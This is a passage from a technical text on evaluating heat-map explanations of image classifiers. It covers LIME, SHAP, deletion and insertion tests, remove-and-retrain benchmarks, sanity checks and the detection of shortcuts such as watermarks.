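The coefficient b_i is the score of superpixel i. Users often limit the explanation to a few superpixels, and Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten in their image example. The model has to run once for each copy, typically about 1,000 times in total.

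The weights affect the scores. If we use all four versions of the two-feature input, with D² as the number of missing features and σ = 1, each feature scores 0.27 under OR and 0.73 under AND. With a very small σ, only the copies closest to the original count, and the scores approach those of occlusion, 0 and 1. With a very large σ, both scores approach 0.5. So a score of 0.27 could belong to a redundant feature or to one that contributes little by itself, and a reader can't tell which from the map alone.

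Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of their method. Greying out superpixels can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They recommend estimating how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user.

### Shapley values

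Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. For a model, one starts with all features missing, adds them one at a time, and records how much each changes the output. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders:

φ_i = sum over S of [|S|! (M - |S| - 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) - v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

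The two features in the model can be added in two orders. Under OR, the first feature added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing. Under AND, the output rises by 1 only when the second feature is added. Each feature comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is 1/2 under both OR and AND.

Shapley values therefore credit the redundant evidence that occlusion misses, but they can't distinguish redundancy from joint need. Without the chest tube, the model would still diagnose a collapsed lung under OR but not under AND, yet the tube scores 1/2 in both cases. The four outputs in the table show which case applies, but this information is lost when the method reduces them to one score per feature.

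Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the main theoretical argument for Shapley values. Among explanations that add up one effect per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores and the baseline output must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must score zero. The third condition, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. The theorem doesn't determine what counts as a feature or how to represent a missing one, so two people can compute correct Shapley values for the same prediction and get different maps.

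Exact calculation requires the model's output for all 2^M subsets of M features. That is 1,024 subsets for ten features and more than a quadrillion for 50 superpixels.

### SHAP and its background sample

SHAP is the framework in which Lundberg and Lee approximate these values. Their Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression as LIME but changes the weight of a copy that keeps k of the M features to

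(M - 1) / [(M choose k) × k × (M - k)]

With this weighting and every subset included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, one runs the model on only a sample of subsets. LIME gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly everything, whereas this formula gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. With ten features, a copy that keeps one has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. The weight is infinite at k = 0 and k = M, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output with all features and its output with none.

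Most models can't accept an input with missing values, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from a background sample of other inputs and averages the outputs. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that computing the scores against each background example separately and then averaging them gives the same result. The usual procedure treats the filled-in values as independent of those kept, so it can produce combinations of values that never occur. This is a particular concern with correlated clinical variables.

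A patch's attribution depends on the background images used for comparison. Suppose a model's score is ten times the brightness of one patch, and the patch has a brightness of 0.6. If the patch's brightness averages 0.4 across the background images, its attribution is 10 × (0.6 - 0.4) = 2. If it averages 0.7, the attribution is -1, and the same patch counts as evidence against the class instead of for it. Both attributions are correct for the background used. Chapagai and colleagues drew their 50 background radiographs from the American hospital where they trained their models. Their SHAP map for a patient in Hanoi therefore explains why the patient's score differs from the average for those 50 images, and differences between hospitals in how they take radiographs could be part of the reason.

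They used expected gradients, which is faster on neural networks but requires access to the gradient. It draws a random background example z and a random point on the straight line from z to the input x, and repeats this many times:

φ_i = average of (x_i - z_i) × ∂f/∂x_i at z + t(x - z), with t random between 0 and 1

With a single background example, this method is Integrated Gradients. With many, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) explains, the scores add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output over the background. Chapagai and colleagues drew 100 samples per map. The scores equal the Shapley values only under further assumptions. For GradientSHAP, a version that also adds noise to the input, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) lists two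 assumptions, that the features are independent and that the model is nearly linear between baseline and input. The minimum function in the discussion of Integrated Gradients violates the second assumption. In that example, the straight-line path assigned all the credit to one feature, while the Shapley values divide it equally. Two studies that both report "SHAP" may therefore have computed different quantities.

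### Choosing the units

Every method that masks parts of an image must define what counts as a part. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested this choice for LIME in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, using a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. They repeated each explanation with new randomly masked copies of the image and measured how well the rankings of the parts agreed, where 1 means the same order every time. They also measured R², the share of the variation in the network's output that LIME's linear model reproduces.

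| Units | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels (Quickshift algorithm) | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| Superpixels (SLIC algorithm) | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around pieces of text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes, with a 30 × 10 grid for the rest | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that units should follow the structure of a document. In their results, though, having few units seems to matter at least as much for stability. The plain grid gave the most repeatable rankings even though it ignores the text, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the rankings much less repeatable. None of the linear models fits very well. Even with text boxes, more than 40% of the variation is unexplained.

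Superpixels also hid a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which models lost accuracy when researchers obscured the codes. In explanations of 60 documents that used text boxes, the code was the most important unit in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code ranked in the top five for only 5 of those 15. Its average rank in the other ten was about 39, so anyone inspecting those maps would probably have missed the shortcut. A superpixel can merge a code with the surrounding paper because the code is small.

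### Choosing the replacement

The value used to replace masked input is rarely neutral. A black patch on a chest radiograph can look like air, so masking may add evidence of a collapsed lung. For photographs, LIME usually fills a masked superpixel with its average colour, which sometimes removes very little information.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, show this with a photograph that a network classified as "band-aid". They tried eight fills, including black, the average colour of the image and the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels. The band-aid did not rank first in any of the eight maps. A flat fill can fail because its colour resembles the object's, or because the outline of the hole still reveals the object.

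Their own method, LILI, uses a generative model to fill the masked area with plausible content, and its map did rank the band-aid first. But a good generative model can also restore the object that was masked. In a photograph of rose hips, a few traces of the fruit remained around the edge of the mask, and the model used them to paint the rose hips back in. Lindl and colleagues had to widen the mask by 8 pixels before the fruit disappeared and the classifier's confidence fell.

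Some generative fills are unrealistic. On a measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, LILI's copies scored 6.7, those with LIME's flat colours scored 30.5, and those from an older painting model scored 56.5. Over 100 photographs, LILI's maps did better than plain LIME's on a test that crops the image to the highlighted region, though the average gain was small compared with the variation between photographs. The band-aid example shows that the fill can determine which region ranks first, but not how often this happens.

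### Choosing the number of samples

RISE, LIME and SHAP use random samples, so two runs on the same image can give different maps. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of copies from 100 to 8,000 and found that runs agreed more as the number increased, but that agreement rose more slowly when there were more units. A number of copies that is enough for a 4 × 4 grid may be far too small for hundreds of superpixels.

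Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 photographs ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.889 for plain LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for the version with the older painting model. The plain LIME figure isn't comparable with the one Telnoff and colleagues report for Quickshift superpixels, which is about half as large. Lindl and colleagues compared only the ten superpixels with the largest scores, while Telnoff and colleagues' document study ranked all of them, including many that presumably score close to zero and easily change rank.

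Better sampling takes more time. Plain LIME took 4.4 seconds per photograph on a modern graphics processor, and LILI took more than 12. Chapagai and colleagues restricted LIME and SHAP to at most 500 radiographs per site because of the computation required. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes a masking method that halves the computing time of earlier ones by spreading its samples more evenly than random sampling would. But more samples remove only the random part of the error. Plain LIME gave the most repeatable maps in the comparison by Lindl and colleagues, but its flat colours hid the band-aid, and a larger sample would have used the same colours.

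## Does removing the highlighted parts change the prediction?

Researchers also use masking to test existing attributions. If the patches a map ranks highest matter most to the prediction, removing them should lower the probability of the predicted class faster than removing other patches. Petsiuk and colleagues turned this idea into two tests, deletion and insertion, because they wanted a measure that doesn't depend on what people expect.

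### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the patches of the image by their attribution, highest first.
2. Run the model on the intact image and note its confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class.
3. Mask the highest-ranked patch, run the model again and note the new confidence.
4. Continue down the ranking until no patch remains.
5. Plot the confidence against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

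A small area is good because it means the confidence fell early. Suppose two maps rank the four patches of an image differently.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

Each step removes a quarter of the image, so it adds 0.25 times the average of the confidence before and after it to the area under the curve. For map A this gives 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.35. Map B does worse because confidence falls most when its last-ranked patch is removed. Both curves start at 0.9 and end at 0.1 because the intact image and the fully masked image are the same for both maps. The test uses only the order of the patches, so it can't show whether the scores have the right size.

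Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the patches in rank order. Here, a large area under the curve is good. If insertion and deletion use the same fill, insertion is the same as deleting the lowest-ranked patches first and reading the curve backwards.

The area under the deletion curve depends on the model as well as the map. For the two-feature model used earlier to compare masking methods, the curve is 1, 1, 0 if either feature suffices, with an area of 0.75. If the model needs both features, the curve is 1, 0, 0, with an area of 0.25. In each case, the curve is the same whichever feature the map ranks first. An area therefore means little without the area for a random order on the same model as a comparison.

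The result also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often work out a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, since an oval region on a plain background might look like a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because the first deletion steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it. The paper also finds that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones, so different maps can score best on the two tests.

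### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar image

An image with a black square is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the images the model was trained on. When blacking out the first patch of map A lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, the curve doesn't show whether the model lost its evidence or the black square itself disrupted the prediction.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph with the mean colour cut their network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task. By this measure, lost information explains only about 13 percentage points of the original network's 76-point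 drop.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network has learned to ignore the fill, so a drop in its accuracy should reflect lost information. The method takes a lot of computation, as the team made 540 altered versions of three photograph collections and trained five networks on each.

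Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

One objection to ROAR is that it tests a new network instead of the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and an artificial example in their paper shows why it matters, although they use the example to argue for retraining. It has 16 features that share a source of noise, and only four of them carry information about the label. The team deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features first. A linear model lost accuracy quickly when these features were removed without retraining, but when it was retrained, it lost none until informative features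 were removed too.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining rewards a completely wrong ranking, but the original model did use the uninformative features. They contain the shared noise, so the least-squares solution gives them nonzero weights to cancel that noise in the informative features. Features used this way are called suppressors. A retrained model can manage without them because it can cancel the noise using the four features that remain. ROAR therefore measures which features a model needs to learn the task, not which features the original model uses.

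Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed area. If a map neatly marks the bird in every photograph, the removed area has the outline of a bird, and the network can recognise the class from the outline.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) also object that ROAR favours blurry maps. They removed half of each photograph in a collection of bird images, without using any attribution to choose the pixels. A retrained network still reached 71.0% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neither choice of pixels contains any information about a model, yet by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a much better explanation.

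The team then smoothed real attribution maps with a filter that uses only the map as input, so it can't add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different smoothing filter improved it in 74. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing brought its own method level with Grad-CAM on ROAR. The gain may be real, since averaging a speckled map over small areas may give a better estimate of which areas matter. The result for the random rectangles is harder to explain this way. It also casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which, as Hooker and colleagues observed, appeared to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

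### Filling the gap from its surroundings

In 2022 Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the image look more natural and the shape of the removed area harder to detect.

However, interpolation can restore the removed evidence. Replacing a few pixels in the middle of a uniformly red object with the average of their neighbours leaves them the same red. ROAD also gives blurry maps better scores. When Song and colleagues repeated their smoothing experiment with it, one filter improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76.

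### Replacing pixels with adversarial ones

In *AIM* (adversarial information masking), Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) "remove" a patch by replacing it with the same patch from an adversarial copy of the image. They make the copy by changing the pixels of the whole image slightly, over ten steps, in the direction that increases the model's error. They set the size of the change so that the model performs at about chance level on the full copy. After the replacement, the image looks nearly the same, but the patch no longer supports the right answer.

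They compared this fill with zeros and with ROAD-style interpolation on three image collections and three convolutional networks. For each fill, they scored how much accuracy fell when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, with higher scores being better. They also calculated the difference between the results of removing the highest-ranked pixels first and removing the lowest-ranked first, which should be zero for a random ranking.

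| Fill | Grad-CAM | Random ranking | Gap for random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.762 | 0.763 | -0.001 |
| Interpolation | 0.800 | 0.535 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial pixels | 0.724 | 0.527 | 0.000 |

When the removed parts are filled with zeros, Grad-CAM looks no better than a random ranking, but it does clearly better with the other two fills. A researcher who used only zeros would have reached a very different, and possibly wrong, conclusion about Grad-CAM. In the last column, AIM has only a slight advantage on images because zeros also pass that check.

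AIM may have its own bias. A small harmful change to a pixel raises the model's error by roughly the size of the change times the size of the gradient. A map of absolute gradients should therefore do well on a test whose fill comes from the gradient, whatever the model used in the original image. Absolute gradients did rank first under AIM on sound waveforms, but the Grad-CAM family ranked higher on images, so this bias can't fully explain the results. Hsieh and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and they note that the results may differ for transformers.

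### Removing tokens from a transformer

In a transformer, researchers can remove a patch more directly by blocking the other tokens from attending to its token. For example, if a token gives three patches attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first patch changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The model then computes its prediction without the patch, so researchers don't have to choose a colour to replace it.

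This works only for models that process separate tokens, so it can't compare a transformer with an ordinary convolutional network. It also doesn't entirely solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because a model trained only on complete images has never processed just half of the tokens.

Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three ordinary fills in their breast MRI study. "Black" and "white" are values far outside the normal range of the scans, and "minimum" is the darkest value in each scan. The dataset has 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The team trained on 792 scans, validated on 114 and tested the maps on the remaining 116. They compared seven attribution methods, five of which explain a specific class. The table gives the deletion areas for those five, where lower is better.

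| Ranking | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order 0.355, and their confidence intervals overlap. Black patches lower the model's confidence quickly almost regardless of where they are. Under attention masking, the method's score barely changed, to 0.336, but the random order's score rose to 0.512 because the model stays confident for longer when unimportant patches are removed cleanly.

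Poolpol and colleagues conclude that explanation methods perform much like random masking when removed patches are filled with a fixed intensity. Their results support this for black but not for white, and filling with the minimum value separates the methods from random masking almost as well as attention masking does. A sensible fill may be good enough when attention masking isn't available. The researchers chose attention masking for their other tests because it is the most principled way to remove a patch. That is a better reason than the wide separation, because a test can separate methods clearly and still rank them wrongly.

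Even with attention masking, which method scores better depends on the test and how much of the curve is counted. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tie over the full deletion curve. Gradient attention rollout does better over the first 30% of the patches, scoring 0.110 against 0.117 (lower is better), while Grad-CAM does better on insertion, scoring 0.637 against 0.621 (higher is better). On scans without a lesion, the two methods scored about the same but produced noticeably different maps.

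### Maps with and without a class

The other two methods in the study, last-layer attention and attention rollout, produce the same map for every class. This puts them at a disadvantage, because deletion measures the model's confidence in one class. To compare all seven methods on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the five class-specific methods by averaging their maps over the three classes.

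Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order, making Grad-CAM the worst of the seven methods. Gradient attention rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with last-layer attention at 0.407 and attention rollout at 0.413. Grad-SAM hardly changed and now had the lowest area, 0.403. The researchers suggest that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from using the class rather than from tracing information through the network better.

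That seems right, but the comparison is rough because the averaged versions also use absolute gradients instead of positive ones, and the study doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. GMAR's deletion area is also 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another for what appears to be the same test, though this doesn't affect the leading methods.

The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Its average AUROC was 0.73, and its AUROC for malignant cases was 0.81. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should be faithful even to a weak model, but they accept that the methods may rank differently on stronger models.

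### Results on other transformers

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on four transformers, using 520 blood cell images and 117 breast ultrasound images. They write that Grad-CAM consistently did better on all four models, but the areas under their deletion curves, where lower is better, don't support this.

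| Model | Blood cells: Grad-CAM | Blood cells: rollout | Ultrasound: Grad-CAM | Ultrasound: rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Grad-CAM did better on DeiT and DINO and worse on ViT and Swin, for both kinds of image. It did somewhat better on insertion, where it was worse only on Swin with blood cells and tied once.

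Barekatain and Glocker also conclude that DINO is the easiest of the four models to explain, and they suggest that hospitals weigh this against its lower accuracy. The areas alone don't support that conclusion. A model whose confidence collapses under any masking will have a small deletion area whatever the map shows, and the study doesn't report results for masking in random order, which would reveal this. Poolpol and colleagues describe their own ranking as consistent with this study because Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout came out strongest, but the earlier study tested only those two methods, so it couldn't have ranked any others above them.

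Other results disagree on whether gradient-based or attention-based methods are more faithful. On chest radiographs, *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023) found a gradient-based method more faithful than an attention-based one. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports the reverse for a small transformer, on which attention rollout had a deletion area of 0.221, against 0.492 for Grad-CAM and 0.480 for a random order. One possible reason is that the second study applied Grad-CAM to the last layer. If a model's prediction uses only the classification token, the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the class score, so their gradient is zero.

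*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared Grad-CAM and attention rollout on 200 images of foot ulcers. Grad-CAM matched the outlines of the wounds better, while attention rollout scored slightly better on a combination of insertion and deletion. Both methods had larger areas under the deletion curve than under the insertion curve, the opposite of what a good map should produce. These studies don't establish a general ranking of methods for transformers, so anyone who wants to use a map on a particular model has to test the candidate methods on that model and compare them with a random order.

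### Testing the tests

*Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) argues that existing evaluations rest on implicit assumptions and don't compare maps fairly or meaningfully. Some researchers have begun to examine the evaluations themselves, as they would any other measuring instrument.

Hsieh and colleagues checked whether a deletion test ranks attribution methods consistently. They ranked the methods once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, then correlated the two rankings. When removed pixels were replaced with zeros, the correlations for the three networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were -0.62, -0.55 and -0.31, so methods that ranked high in one test tended to rank low in the other. AIM gave the highest correlation in 30 of 48 combinations of data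 and model, but most of these involved sound or brain recordings. On ImageNet, interpolation was more consistent than AIM for all three networks, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.82. Hsieh and colleagues warn that this consistency may come partly from evidence that interpolation leaves in the image.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrow a reliability check from psychological testing. They treat every image as a rater who ranks the attribution methods, and they measure how well the raters agree:

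α = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance. The team calculated α for a family of metrics that need no masking. They joined four photographs into a mosaic, two of the target class and two of other classes, and measured how much of the attribution fell on the target-class photographs. For one network, the simplest of these metrics had an α of 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. For a smaller network, α stayed below 0.6.

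A metric can be fairly reliable on one model and much less reliable on another. The metrics also usually ranked the methods differently, though each was reasonably consistent by itself, and no method did well on all of them. Fresz and colleagues point out that these metrics can also be misleading. A method that put all its attribution on a single pixel of the right photograph would get a perfect score every time without explaining the prediction.

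## Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

Researchers can also test a heat map by changing the model and keeping the image the same, the reverse of a masking test. If the map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

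The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers in steps, starting at the output and working back towards the image. After each step, the researchers computed a new map and compared it with the original. Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, took 17 steps, after which nothing it had learned remained. One measure of similarity was rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels rank in the same order in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look and is 1 for identical pictures.

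The second test trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled. Since a handwritten 3 may now carry the label 7, the network can only memorise each image's label. The team's networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't explain how images relate to their labels.

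Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were random. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, hardly changed either.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had become random. The rank correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but dropped to about zero almost immediately when they kept them. Many pixels had switched between evidence for the class and evidence against it, and a map that shows only the size of the scores hides this. The bird remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. When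 the team multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, its structure still showed.

### Why guided backpropagation resembles an edge detector

An edge detector marks abrupt changes in an image's brightness. It uses no trained model, yet its output closely resembles a guided backpropagation map. Viewers may accept such a picture as an explanation because they expect a network to use an object's outline.

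A network with a single convolutional layer shows how edges can appear without any learning. Suppose the network slides a filter with two arbitrary weights, -2 and 3, along a row of pixels, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

f = sum over j of ReLU(-2x_j + 3x_(j+1))

The brightness of the row drops from 2 to 1. Each unit in the bright part receives -4 + 6 = 2 and each unit in the dark part receives -2 + 3 = 1, so they are all on. The unit that spans the drop receives -4 + 3 = -1 and is off. A pixel normally feeds two active units, so its gradient is 3 - 2 = 1. The two pixels at the drop each feed only one active unit, so their gradients are 3 and -2. The map is therefore flat across the bright and dark parts and stands out only at the drop.

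This example uses the plain gradient, which changed in deep networks when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, even in networks with random weights.

### Criticism and repair of the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both objects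 for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

The evidence is mainly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. On ordinary photographs, a user still couldn't tell a trained network's map from a random network's. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass it on their tasks.

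Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test and masking tests rank methods differently. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP had done worse on the weight test than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but they were better at finding regions that mattered to the prediction. The comparison doesn't include an edge detector, which might also do well on photographs where the evidence lies along an object's outline.

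One cause of the conflict is noise. Two unrelated noise patterns have an SSIM close to zero, so a method that produced random speckles would get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients in deep networks are speckled, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

Maps can also stay similar because of the order of scrambling. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image. If they do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after scrambling. Strong responses also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units has responses ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and random weights happen to give the large group a positive total. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the small group's total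 has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry responses past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the class scores before and after the team scrambled a layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

Binder and colleagues still accept that an explanation should change when the model does. They recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling changes the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. They also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that Integrated Gradients passes if its scores keep their signs.

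*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes to these checks. The first averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before comparing them, and scrambles the network from the bottom up. Averaging made the speckled gradient methods look worse, as expected, but it reduced the largest gap between methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. This noise therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

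The second repair doesn't compare two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how widely the scores in each map are spread, using their entropy, and computes

(entropy after scrambling - entropy before) / entropy before

For example, if half the scores fall into each of two bins, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If the scrambled network's scores spread evenly over four bins, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39, and the result is 1. A method that always produced noise would score about 0, because its entropy would be high both times. Hedström and colleagues tried ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best.

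Researchers still use the original version. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new transformer, measures rank correlation without signs, and takes the low similarity as evidence that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong, because random speckles would also have given a low similarity.

### The horse photographs

Scrambling destroys everything a network has learned. In practice, it is more useful to know whether a map can reveal one particular thing a model has learned, such as a shortcut. The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions.

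The team applied LRP to two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both recognised horses accurately. The neural network's map marked the horse and rider, but the older model's map marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark naming their source. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from Flickr, and the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition didn't notice the watermarks for years.

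Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested whether the older model relied on the tag, as the map suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the older model's prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These tests are much stronger evidence than the map because they show directly that the tag changed the prediction.

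They also developed a way to search a whole dataset by grouping similar heat maps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. It separated four strategies for recognising horses, two of which relied on the tag. It also showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make the images square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. People had already inspected the network's maps for all 20 classes without noticing this.

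The tag also misled a very different model, the anomaly detector in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). The detector learned to treat horses as anomalies among other photographs, and its heat maps again highlighted the watermark.

### Shortcuts that the user doesn't know about

A tag in the corner is easy to recognise as a problem once a map marks it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users who don't know what to look for. They added shortcuts to hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs, using a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that always appeared with one class. They counted a model as using the shortcut if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as clean if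 it changed fewer than 10%.

The table gives the SSIM for the hospital tag on hand radiographs. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
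| Shortcut model and clean model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can mark a visible shortcut when the user has an image that contains it. The second row shows that they also mark the tag for models that don't use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the clean model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

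The third row represents a user who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. But by their own scale, most of these scores indicate only weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ. That difference may not help the user, who has one model and no clean version to compare it with. The maps of two clean models might also differ this much because the models started from different random weights.

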